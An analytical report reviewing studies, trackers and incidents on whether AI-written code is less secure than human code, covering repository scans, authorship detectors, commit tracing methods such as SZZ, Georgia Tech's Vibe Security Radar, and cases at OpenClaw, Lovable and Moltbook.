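The trials with people used older models than the tests of models alone.

| Study | Models | People who wrote code | Main obstacle to a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex, before ChatGPT | 47 | Obsolete model |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex, before ChatGPT | 58 | One exercise; students only |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot, in a study from 2024 | 25 | Few people, two tasks |
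| Jost and colleagues | Free Gemini and Gemini Advanced | 159, of whom 138 wrote working code | One task; unequal shares of working code |
| Mousavi and colleagues | GPT-4o, from 2024 | 44 | Almost everyone made the same mistakes |
| *BaxBench* | 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 | None | No human baseline |
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | No human baseline; the vendor's own tool |
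| Veracode | 11 new models, including GPT-5.5 | None | No human baseline; the vendor's own scanner |
| Farinha | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | None | No human baseline; one attempt per task |
| Andročec | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | None | No human baseline; unconfirmed findings |

Cost and time explain much of the gap. Jost and colleagues paid 189 people $60 each, about $11,000 in total, and had to discard the results of 30 of them. Mousavi and colleagues spent nearly three months recruiting. Farinha's main BaxBench run cost $33. A research group can test a new model within days of its release, but recruiting for, running and publishing a trial with people takes so long that the model tested is usually out of date by the time the results appear.

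It is hard to say in which direction the old results mislead. Newer models appear to do better on BaxBench, and Andročec's agents did better when given a security paragraph, so a repeat of the Gemini trial might show a larger benefit. But Veracode's average has stayed between 55% and 56% since its first report in 2025.

People also work differently now. In the Gemini trial, participants said they adopted about 57% of the tool's suggestions, and those with more programming experience wrote safer code. With a coding agent, a person may write none of the code and, in vibe coding, read none of it either. The trials measured programmers using an assistant, so they can't show how an agent working alone compares with a programmer. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task to an agent with nobody checking its work, to programmers without AI, and to programmers working with the agent.

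## What repositories show about AI-written code in use

In a real project, a developer chooses the task, keeps or discards the model's code, perhaps edits it, and often has a colleague review it. Researchers who study repositories, which hold a project's code and the history of its changes, measure the code that remains after these steps. That code is closer to what attackers encounter than an experiment's output is, but the researchers don't control the task and often can't be sure who wrote a given line. Nearly all of them count static analysis findings, so flaws like the clinic's missing access rule rarely appear in their figures.

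### Scans of AI-written code alone

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for code comments that credit an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". They kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, then dropped 586 in which the phrase appeared outside a comment. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, found no CWE-classified weakness in 87.9% of the remaining 7,117 files.

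The study has no human-written files for comparison, so the 12.1% of files with a weakness could be higher or lower than the share among human-written files in the same projects. Nearly all the files have comments crediting ChatGPT, in versions available by early 2024, and these comments don't show how much of each file the model wrote.

Depending on the AI tool, 16% to 19% of Python files had a weakness, as did about 9% of JavaScript files and 2.5% to 7.1% of TypeScript files. The 7.1% represents two of the 28 Copilot TypeScript files that CodeQL could read. Schreiber and Tippe also conclude that Copilot writes safer Python than ChatGPT, with one weakness per 1,739 lines against one per 399. But by their totals, Copilot's Python had the higher rate, with 238 weaknesses in 38,697 lines, or one per 163, against ChatGPT's 2,468 in 565,991, or one per 229. The two calculations may count lines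 differently, but a ranking that changes with the calculation is a poor guide to choosing a tool.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined changes instead of whole files. They collected 302,579 commits whose records name one of five AI tools, from 6,299 repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). They ran static analysis on the affected files just before and just after each commit, and counted only new findings on lines the commit had changed, which excludes older mistakes in the same files.

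About 9% of the commits added at least one finding, and 1.7% added a security finding. Of the 484,366 findings, 89.3% were code smells, which are untidy patterns such as unused variables, and 4.7% concerned security. The most common security finding, 38% of those concerning security, was code that builds a file path in a way that might let an attacker reach other files. In one Microsoft project, Copilot added a database query that put a user-supplied table name straight into the SQL. A maintainer removed it several weeks later.

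The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 security findings for each one they removed. A growing project tends to gain findings whoever writes the code, so this ratio is alarming only if the ratio for human commits is lower. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so some commits that appeared human would include AI-written code.

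By the end of the study, 22.7% of the findings were still in the latest version of the code. The share barely depended on age, at 21.3% for findings less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Findings that disappear therefore seem to do so early, and the rest tend to stay. For example, in December 2024 the coding agent Devin added a request to another server without setting a time limit, and the problem was still there at the end of the study.

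Liu and colleagues do not report survival by type of finding, so the findings that persist may be mostly untidy code. They also count a finding as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason. Two of the researchers checked a sample of about 100 findings by hand and found that 86% were real problems, though not necessarily ones an attacker could use.

### Guessing which code a model wrote

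Comments and commit records miss most AI use, so Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that works from the code itself. In *AI Code in the Wild*, they applied it to changes from 2022 to mid-2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records.

The detector was right about 72% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files. Its published precision and recall imply that it labels about 29% of human files as AI-written and catches about 72% of those that really are. If the true AI share is *p*, the share it reports is roughly

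0.29 + 0.44*p*.

The detector flagged 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, which would mean a true share of about 39%. It flagged 25% of Java files and 27% of C files, fewer than it should flag even if people had written every file. Its error rate must therefore vary between kinds of code, and the human-written files used to test it date from 2008 to 2010, so the 39% is only a rough estimate.

The same problem affects estimates of where AI-written code is concentrated. The detector labelled 39% of documentation files as AI-written, 34% of core program logic files, 22% of tests and 10% of configuration files. On these figures, AI was more common in core logic than in tests, although the paper's abstract lists tests among the places where AI is concentrated.

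The detector attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in the CVE-linked changes to people and the rest to AI. False alarms could account for all of AI's share, so it does not show how many vulnerabilities AI introduced. AI's share was much higher in two CWE classes, at 51% of the cases of badly escaped output (CWE-1236) and 43% of the cases of one kind of weak cryptography (CWE-916). The paper is inconsistent about whether AI did more harm than good. Its comparison by language shows AI with a larger share of introduced flaws than of fixes in every language, but its account of 2022 and most of 2023 has AI fixing flaws at a higher rate than it introduced them.

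Wang and colleagues also say in their abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects because developers share the same models. This is plausible, since thousands of people who make similar requests to one model may get the same mistake. An attacker who learned to exploit one copy could then look for the others. However, the body of the paper gives no count of these templates, so their frequency is unknown.

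### Comparisons with matched human code

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comment as Schreiber and Tippe, but identified the function or file each comment described. For each piece of AI-written code, they chose up to two human-written pieces from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length, preferably from a nearby folder. The human code had to predate the project's first visible use of AI. They matched about 37,000 functions and similar units, and about 7,500 whole files.

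CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. For high-risk alerts the rates were almost the same, 0.514 and 0.52. Most of the overall gap comes from unused or ineffective code, which made up 51% of the human alerts and 45% of the AI ones. Without those alerts, the rates are about 5.6 for AI and 6.6 for people. The study therefore gives little evidence that the AI-written code was safer, though it had less unused or ineffective code.

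High-risk alerts were more frequent in AI-written code than in human-written code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, less frequent for C++, Java and Python, and about equally frequent for TypeScript.

Matching within a repository removes differences between projects, such as how much outside attention they get, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be more careful than those who don't, and the sample includes only AI-written code that somebody decided to keep. The human code also comes from an earlier period, so tools, dependencies and staff may have changed in between.

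Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, have a closer match but no code in use. They extend the comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues to 787,562 functions from open-source projects. Three models wrote each function again from its description and header, and Semgrep, another static analysis tool, scanned all the versions. These are the shares of functions with at least one security finding:

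| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java. In C, the shares were similar, but the human code had the most high-severity findings, at 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Most of that difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of reserved memory.

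The C result depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line, because the models wrote much shorter functions. Human C functions averaged 26.4 lines, against 14.5 for the OpenAI model, 12.5 for Qwen and 7.1 for DeepSeek. Human code had the most high-severity findings per function, but per 1,000 lines it had about 1.8, against 1.5 for the OpenAI model, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are shorter partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases, so they may do less as well as contain less that can go wrong.

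DeepSeek's Java comes closest to the repeated templates that the *AI Code in the Wild* abstract describes. Writing sensitive information to log files and leaving debugging code in place account for 62% of the findings in that code. All three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026; the OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo. A later check of Claude Opus 4.8 produced security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, but Improta and colleagues chose those tasks from the ones most prone to problems.

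### What happened after the merge

A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and then merge or reject. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, 33,596 by five coding agents and 4,027 by people. Because the agents work under identifiable accounts or labels, the study can compare them with one another as well as with people.

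Most of the results rest on samples smaller than the headline number. Only 26,283 pull requests were merged and had a full 90 days of later history, and Kraishan scanned the added lines of only 8,933 for text patterns linked to eight CWE classes, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Hard-coded credentials account for much of the gap, appearing in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

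Claude Code was the exception, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests. But its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Longer changes are more likely to contain at least one match, so the percentage is a poor measure of the quality of each line.

Maintainers sometimes revert a change, which means undoing it. The agents differed widely on this measure:

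| Who opened the pull request | Merged and followed for 90 days | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |

The five agents' combined revert rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate. However, Codex supplied three-quarters of those pull requests, and the other four agents have a combined rate of about 13%, slightly above the human rate. Whether AI code appears to be reverted more or less often than human code therefore depends on Codex's share of the sample.

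The comparison with human pull requests is also weaker than it looks. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 repositories that also supplied the human ones. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so a revert of some other change to that file could be counted as a revert of the pull request.

Mao and colleagues also tracked later changes to the code, with results less favourable to AI. Over seven days, the AI commits needed about as much further work as the human ones. Over 90 days, they were edited more and were slightly more likely to lead to a commit labelled as a fix. The AI commits came from a later period than the human ones, so part of the difference may come from projects becoming busier and editing all their files more often. Kraishan avoids this problem by comparing agents and people who worked in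 the same months.

A follow-up rate would be more informative if compared with chance. Suppose human bug fixes make up 20% of a project's commits and immediately follow 15% of its AI commits. The bug-fix precedence ratio is then 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, so fixes follow AI commits less often than expected by chance. A ratio below one would not prove that the AI commits were sounder, because it could also occur if developers gave AI the easy work or if the fixes came several commits later. The ratio is especially likely to miss security flaws, since those that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied took four years on average to fix.

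There is good evidence that developers give AI different work from what they do themselves. Mao and colleagues found that 62% of AI commits came within 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of human ones, which suggests that developers use AI a little less when stability matters most. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found that agents that show up in pull requests, such as Codex, appear mostly to build features, while those that show up in commits, such as Claude Code, appear mostly to do maintenance. A count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code use, so Kraishan's 459 Claude Code pull requests are probably a poor sample of how people use it.

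### Before and after a project adopts AI

A difference-in-differences study measures whether whole projects get better or worse once they start using AI, which comparing AI commits with human ones can't show. It compares the change in those projects with the change in similar projects that did not adopt AI.

Suppose a group of projects averages 200 static analysis warnings each when it adopts a coding agent and 260 six months later, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, similar projects without an agent go from 180 to 207, a rise of 15%. At that rate, the adopters would have reached 230 without the agent. The agent's estimated effect is therefore an increase of about 13% (260 ÷ 230 ≈ 1.13).

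The method removes lasting differences between the groups, such as one group always having had untidier code, and the effects of events that affect both, such as a new rule in the scanner. It assumes that without the agent, the adopters would have changed in the same way as the other projects. If projects tend to adopt an agent just as they begin a big rewrite, the estimated effect of the agent will include the effects of the rewrite.

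Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, dated a project's adoption of agents from its first pull request by an agent. They matched each adopter with projects in the same language that had similar activity in earlier months. Later adopters could also serve as controls until they adopted an agent. They ran separate estimates for projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent and for those that had already used an AI-assisted code editor.

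| Average change after adoption | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | Already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% * | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% * | −6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +18% * | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% * | +43% * |

\* Statistically significant.

The paper's headline figures, about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, are roughly the averages of the two columns. The rise in warnings is statistically significant only in the first group. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible range is a rise of about 7% to 29% in the first group, and from a fall of 5% to a rise of 49% in the second. The second group had only 73 control projects. Its complexity was already high two months before adoption, which suggests that something other than the agent affected it. Agarwal and colleagues call such early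 differences concerning, but they don't think there were enough of them to violate the method's main assumption.

The approach comes from an earlier study, by He and colleagues, of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. According to Liu and colleagues, that study found a brief gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity. All three researchers on the agent study also worked on the Cursor study, so the agent study's result is a useful repetition with newer tools but not an independent check.

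Hidden AI use probably pulls these estimates towards zero, because any control projects that use AI without showing it shrink the difference between the two groups. The problem could be large. Khosravani and Mockus combined several kinds of evidence to find 850,157 Claude Code commits in one collection. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them.

More warnings also don't necessarily mean more vulnerabilities, because a warning marks a pattern that only sometimes causes trouble, and most warnings have nothing to do with security. In a project with 200 warnings, about 9 would concern security if the mix matched what Liu and colleagues found. An 18% rise would add 36 warnings. If all 36 were unused variables, the security risk would stay the same, but if all were security findings, the number of security warnings would rise fivefold, from 9 to 45. Agarwal and colleagues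 report one total for all kinds of warnings, so we can't tell from their result how many of the added ones concern security. Higher complexity is a more indirect concern, because it makes code harder to review and may hide later mistakes.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the conflicts involve studies that count different things.

| Study | Unit | AI compared with human work | What could tilt the result |
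|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Alerts per 1,000 lines | Fewer alerts overall, equal high-risk alerts | Only AI code that developers credited and kept |
| Improta and colleagues | Functions with a finding | Worse in Python and Java, mixed in C | Old models; nobody edited the output |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a suspicious pattern | Fewer | Developers choose the agents' tasks; eight patterns only |
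| Agarwal and colleagues | Warnings per project | More | Hidden AI use in controls; adopters may differ |

The sharpest disagreement is over languages. In Python and Java, Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in AI-written code, while Improta and colleagues found more high-severity findings in the models' Java and more functions with findings in both languages. In C, Mao and colleagues got the worse result for AI-written code and Improta and colleagues the better one. Counting Improta's findings per line removes much of the disagreement over C, because two of the three models then do no better than people. It widens the disagreement over Python and Java, because the models' functions in those languages were also about half as long as people's. The most likely explanation for the remaining disagreement is human filtering. A developer who sees that a model's code prints a password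 to a log file can delete the line before committing it, and nobody did that for Improta's functions. The studies also used different scanners, which look for different patterns, and no one has run both scanners on both sets of code.

The results from Kraishan and from Agarwal and colleagues can both be true. A project that merges many more changes can gain warnings even if each change is less likely to be flawed. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the size of each codebase. Their scanner also applied many more rules than Kraishan's eight patterns, so it could detect problems that Kraishan didn't look for.

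Complexity follows a similar pattern. Mao and colleagues found only tiny differences in structure between AI-written and human-written functions matched by length. If agents write longer functions or more of them, the added complexity would show up in measurements of a whole project but not in that comparison.

The findings of Liu and colleagues look worse than Kraishan's mainly because they have no human comparison. They show AI commits adding 1.5 security findings for each one removed, but human commits might have a similar ratio, which nobody has measured with the same method. In Kraishan's sample, human pull requests contained suspicious patterns more often than the agents' did.

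These studies also provide the least evidence about the software with the fewest checks. Kraishan required repositories to have about 100 stars, as did Liu and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues required ten to keep out toy projects. A vibe-coded booking site for a clinic would probably have no stars and no public repository. Projects that attract stars usually have maintainers who review contributions, so the results come from AI-written code that is better supervised than much of it.

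## How to establish that AI wrote the faulty code

Repository studies start with AI-written code and look for flaws in it. To find out whether AI caused a particular vulnerability, researchers have to work in the other direction:

1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Trace the repaired code back to the introducing commit, the change that first put the vulnerability into the project.
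3. Look for signs that an AI tool wrote that commit.
4. Decide whether the AI's text created the vulnerability or only sat near it.

Many vulnerabilities drop out at the start, because nobody has published a fix that outsiders can examine.

### From the fix to the introducing commit

Most tracing relies on `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. In 2005 Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published an algorithm based on the same idea, called SZZ after their initials. It assumes that the lines a fix deletes or rewrites were the faulty ones, and traces the bug to the commits that last changed them before the fix.

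SZZ often misidentifies the commit that introduced a vulnerability. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested basic SZZ on 557 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, whose origins the researchers had established by hand. It found the right commit for 42% of them, but only 18% of the roughly 1,270 commits it named were right. SZZ did better on 755 Linux kernel flaws in *TraceVIC* (Tanish, Okhravi and colleagues, 2026), where it found 69% of the origins and half of the commits it named were right. On 100 Java vulnerabilities in *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it found 44% of the origins, and only 7% of the commits it named were right.

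SZZ has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines, which was the case for 24% of the Linux fixes and 16% of Qi's. The fix for the clinic's database would also only add lines, because nobody had written the access rules.

SZZ can also trace the wrong line. In ksmbd, a Linux component for sharing files over a network, developers fixed a memory error by adding a condition to an existing check. SZZ therefore identifies the commit that last changed the check, but the dangerous code was a later line that used the unchecked value.

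Even when SZZ starts from the right line, it can pick the wrong commit. In a Linux flaw disclosed in 2014, which let attackers exhaust a machine's memory, developers had changed the relevant line five times before the fix, and the third change created the flaw. Basic SZZ picks the latest change and a variant called V-SZZ picks the earliest, so both get this case wrong.

Errors in tracing a fault to the change that introduced it can bias a comparison between people and AI. AI-written code is mostly recent, so a method that picks the latest change will sometimes attribute a fault to an AI agent that only reformatted the line, when a person had made the mistake years earlier. A method that picks the earliest change tends to attribute faults to people.

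Newer methods are more accurate. Tanish and colleagues' TraceVIC ranks all the commits in a line's history by how likely each is to have created the flaw, and its top choice was right for 75% of the Linux flaws. Finding the release that introduced a flaw is easier than finding the commit, because picking any commit in that release gives the right answer. On a combined measure of precision and recall, Qi and colleagues' own method scored 95% at listing the affected versions of the text editor Vim, but 76% at naming the commit. Tracing is better at showing roughly when a flaw appeared than who wrote it.

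### The traces that AI tools leave

Khosravani and Mockus sort the traces of coding agents into four kinds, and checked samples of each by hand.

| Trace | Example | Matches that were genuine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands, an agent that commits under its own account | 100% | Misses agents that work under a developer's name |
| Message signature | A "Generated with Claude Code" line or a co-author credit in the commit message | 75% in data to October 2025, 91% in data to April 2026 | Developers can remove it |
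| Author suffix | "(aider)" after the developer's name | 79%, then 87% | Few tools use one |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude | 92% | Shows that a project set up a tool, not which code the tool wrote |

Searching by bot account produced no false matches, but it found only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that all the methods found together. Searching for message signatures found nearly all the rest. The true share for bot accounts is probably below 3.3%, because the total leaves out commits with no trace of Claude Code.

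Merging can also erase evidence that AI wrote the code. One large collection includes 814,522 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits that carried its mark. They attribute the gap to squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can drop the agent's name. When that happens, `git blame` shows only a person's name.

Searches for AI involvement can also produce false matches. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for agents in the commits cited by GitHub's reviewed security advisories. They found matches in 498 advisories and discarded 29 because a person shared a name with a tool. Of the remaining 469, 21 rested only on instruction or configuration files, and 448 directly credited an agent with helping to fix the flaw. Treating a signature on the fix as evidence of who wrote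 the flaw would have blamed AI for hundreds of vulnerabilities that it had helped to fix.

### Commits without a signature

Signatures are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its credit with any text, Cursor lets them switch it off, and the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's code editor changed in three consecutive releases, according to Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*

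Researchers removed the signatures from agents' commits, trained detectors on some projects, and tested whether they could recognise agents' commits in others. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits. The best detector on the full test set caught about half of these, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were agents' work. In 1,000 commits, it would flag about 88, of which 29 would be correct.

The detectors relied mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the detectors did only a little better than chance on Claude Code. A developer who told the agent to write short messages would therefore remove much of the evidence. The detector that Wang and colleagues ran on CVE-linked changes used only the code, which helps explain its many false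 alarms.

Without a reliable detector, some disputes over whether AI wrote code cannot be settled. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of an open-source media player who rejected a contribution of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits carried no signature, and the available evidence does not show who was right.

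### Whether the AI's text was the flaw

An AI signature on the commit identified as introducing a vulnerability is not enough to establish that AI wrote the faulty code. Tanish and colleagues count a commit as the origin only if it created the vulnerable condition. They exclude later commits that exposed an existing flaw and earlier commits whose harmless code became dangerous after a later change.

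A suspected commit can be tested by checking whether the project was already vulnerable just before it. Cao and colleagues had a language model repeat this check, moving back through the history until the flaw disappeared. In one of their cases, the account management program Apache Syncope hid users' security answers but allowed searches on them, so an attacker could work out an answer by trying different searches. The fix changed eight places in five files, but the only change that mattered was to a list of fields excluded from searches. Developers had edited the list several times, but no version had included the security answers, so the flaw dated from the commit that created the list. If an AI agent had tidied that list last year, `git blame` would have named the agent even though the flaw was older.

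A signature also covers a whole commit, so a person may have written the faulty lines. Among 146 genuine message signatures that Khosravani and Mockus checked, seven were on commits that people had written with an agent credited as co-author. A developer can also edit an agent's code before committing it, and the commit doesn't show which lines the developer changed.

### Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar

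Vibe Security Radar, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), applies the whole procedure to public vulnerability records. According to its description, it collects advisories published since May 2025, finds the fixes, runs `git blame`, and searches the resulting commits for the signatures of about 40 tools. Language models then judge whether the AI-written commit caused the flaw. SSLab puts the precision of the screening stage at about 80%, after which an AI agent with access to the project's history investigates further. If the agent caught none of the remaining errors, about one case in five would be wrong.

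By 20 March 2026 the researchers had linked 74 vulnerabilities to AI tools among 43,849 advisories, as The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports. Four days later, the dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* showed 78 among 46,831, and only 24% of those advisories had a linked fix. (The dashboard calls all the cases CVEs, though some have only a GitHub advisory number.) Dividing the two totals gives

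78 ÷ 46,831 ≈ 0.17%,

which makes AI look responsible for one vulnerability in 600. But the researchers could not have attributed the 76% without a linked fix to AI, whatever had written them. Leaving those out gives

78 ÷ (0.24 × 46,831) ≈ 0.7%.

That is about one in 144, but it isn't a rate of AI harm. The roughly 11,000 advisories with a fix include some for unsigned AI-written code, which the method counts as human-written. Because the denominator is a number of flaws, the result can't show how many flaws AI adds per line or per application. The numerator counts each flaw once, regardless of its severity or whether anyone exploited it. It includes a flaw that let anyone become an administrator of a program called MyTube without logging in, and a weakness in an encryption library that an attacker can exploit only with physical access to the device.

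Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio. Zhao argued that the low number must reflect blind spots in detection, because Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public GitHub commits and AI-written code could not credibly be that much safer than human code.

The Radar has blind spots, but the age of most flaws could also explain its low number. On the curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted, about 22% of the flaws that developers fix at any time are less than a year old. If Claude Code had written 4% of all code for exactly one year, with as many flaws per line as people, it would account for about 0.22 × 4% ≈ 0.9% of the flaws being fixed, close to the Radar's 0.7%. The comparison is rough, because commits are not lines, flaws in small web projects may surface sooner, and Claude Code's share was lower for most of that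 year. Still, 0.7% is compatible with AI-written code being safer than human code, equally safe or less safe.

The monthly count rose from 6 cases in January to 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 for the seven months before January. More AI-written code would produce such a rise, but so would the delayed discovery of flaws in code from 2025.

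A copy of the dashboard archived in June 2026 still ended at 24 March, so its figures predate most of the year's surge in disclosures. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub in 2026 up to 23 September, against fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. An updated percentage would be hard to compare with the March figures, because if many of the extra advisories describe old flaws, AI's share would fall even if AI-written code had not improved.

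### OpenClaw's missing signatures

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people connect to their chat services, shows how much the Radar can miss. By March it had more than 300 security advisories, and Zhao says its developers relied heavily on vibe coding. They had removed most of the AI tools' traces, so the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 cases. One was a permission check that Claude Code had helped write. It compared a list of approved user IDs with display names, which users can change, so an attacker could get in by using an approved ID as a display name.

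In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-caused cases is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. OpenClaw alone could account for much of that. If AI had caused all 300 of its flaws, the total would rise from 74 to about 354, even without new cases from other projects. But developers may have written unsigned commits themselves, even in a heavily vibe-coded project, and most projects use AI less than OpenClaw does. Its ratio of confirmed to suspected cases is therefore a poor guide to other open-source software.

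OpenClaw also accounts for about 20 of the 74 confirmed cases, and for five of the ten most recent on the March dashboard, so a change in how closely people examine this one project could noticeably change the total. Segal and colleagues counted 629 reviewed advisories for it by 23 September, more than for any other project on GitHub.

The Georgia Tech team plans to identify unsigned AI-written code by how it names variables, structures functions and handles errors. Horikawa and colleagues' results suggest this will be difficult, since their detectors did worst when given only the code.

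### Errors in both directions

| Source of error | Effect on the count of AI-caused flaws |
|---|---|
| The code is private, or nobody published a fix | Too low |
| The tool leaves no signature, or someone removed it | Too low |
| The fix only adds lines, so basic tracing finds no origin | Too low |
| Tracing picks an agent's later edit to a person's faulty line | Too high |
| A person shares a name with a tool | Too high |
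| A person wrote the faulty lines in a commit that credits an agent | Too high |
| The model that judges the cause makes a mistake | Either way |

These undercounts multiply. Suppose AI-written code caused 1,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. If 24% have a linked fix, tracing finds the right commit for 70% of those, and half of those commits still carry an AI tool's signature, researchers would confirm 84. If 90% carried a signature, they would confirm 151. A tracker's count could therefore nearly double just because developers stopped removing signatures.

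The same problem distorts comparisons between tools. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March and Copilot for four, with none for Codex. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. If two tools each caused 100 flaws, but one signed 80% of its commits and the other 10%, the first would appear eight times as dangerous, so the count favors companies whose tools leave fewer signatures.

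Horikawa and colleagues recommend that tools record authorship in a form that survives edits and squash merges, such as signed data attached to each commit. This would help identify code from agents that make their own commits, but not code that a developer copied from a chatbot and committed by hand.

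## Incidents blamed on AI-written code, case by case

Tracing a flaw to the commit that introduced it requires the project's history, but the companies behind most well-known incidents keep theirs private. The best remaining evidence is a primary account from the researchers who found the fault or the company that ran the system. Five questions help decide how much of a case to blame on AI: what failed, who or what wrote the faulty part, which ordinary control was missing, whether people had made the same mistake before, and what the primary account contains.

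A case is established if the record shows that AI wrote the faulty part or took the damaging action. It is contributory if AI played a part but something else was the main cause, and disputed if the published accounts conflict or leave AI's role unclear. AI is wrongly blamed if the record points to a cause that doesn't involve it.

### Lovable's open databases

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from written instructions. In March 2025 researchers found that many of these applications let strangers read their users' data, and in some cases change it. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that the applications run mostly in the visitor's browser and rely on outside services for logins and storage. These real applications had the same flaw as the clinic's. Many of their databases had no row-level security rules, or had rules that didn't match what the page showed.

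The technical advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) covers every Lovable project that uses a database and dates from 15 April 2025 or earlier, and it lists no fixed version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and counts more than 170 exposed applications, all under the same CVE record.

Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*. That argument concerns who should have written the rules, not whether the generated sites lacked them. Many customers use such a service because they can't write code, so they are poorly equipped to notice a missing rule.

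People were leaving out permission checks long before Lovable existed, and there is little evidence of harm in 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database, includes a CISA assessment from that June. CISA listed only a proof of concept, meaning somebody had shown an attack would work.

By November 2026 there was a larger count. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that researchers analysed 159,041 Lovable applications and found about 4,000 leaking private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. That is about 2.5%. The rise from 170 to 4,000 doesn't show that the problem grew, because the count also depends on how many applications researchers examined. Without the same scan of small applications written by hand, we also can't tell whether AI did worse than people would have.

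Some applications built with Lovable's AI are known to have had a serious flaw, but the company and its critics disagree about who was responsible for preventing it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous within days in early 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook". That is better evidence of who wrote the code than most commit histories provide.

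Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers browsed Moltbook as ordinary users and, after a few minutes, found the key to its Supabase database in the site's public JavaScript. Supabase intends such keys to be public, but Moltbook had no row-level security rules, so the key let anyone read and write every table. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained users' OpenAI keys in plain text.

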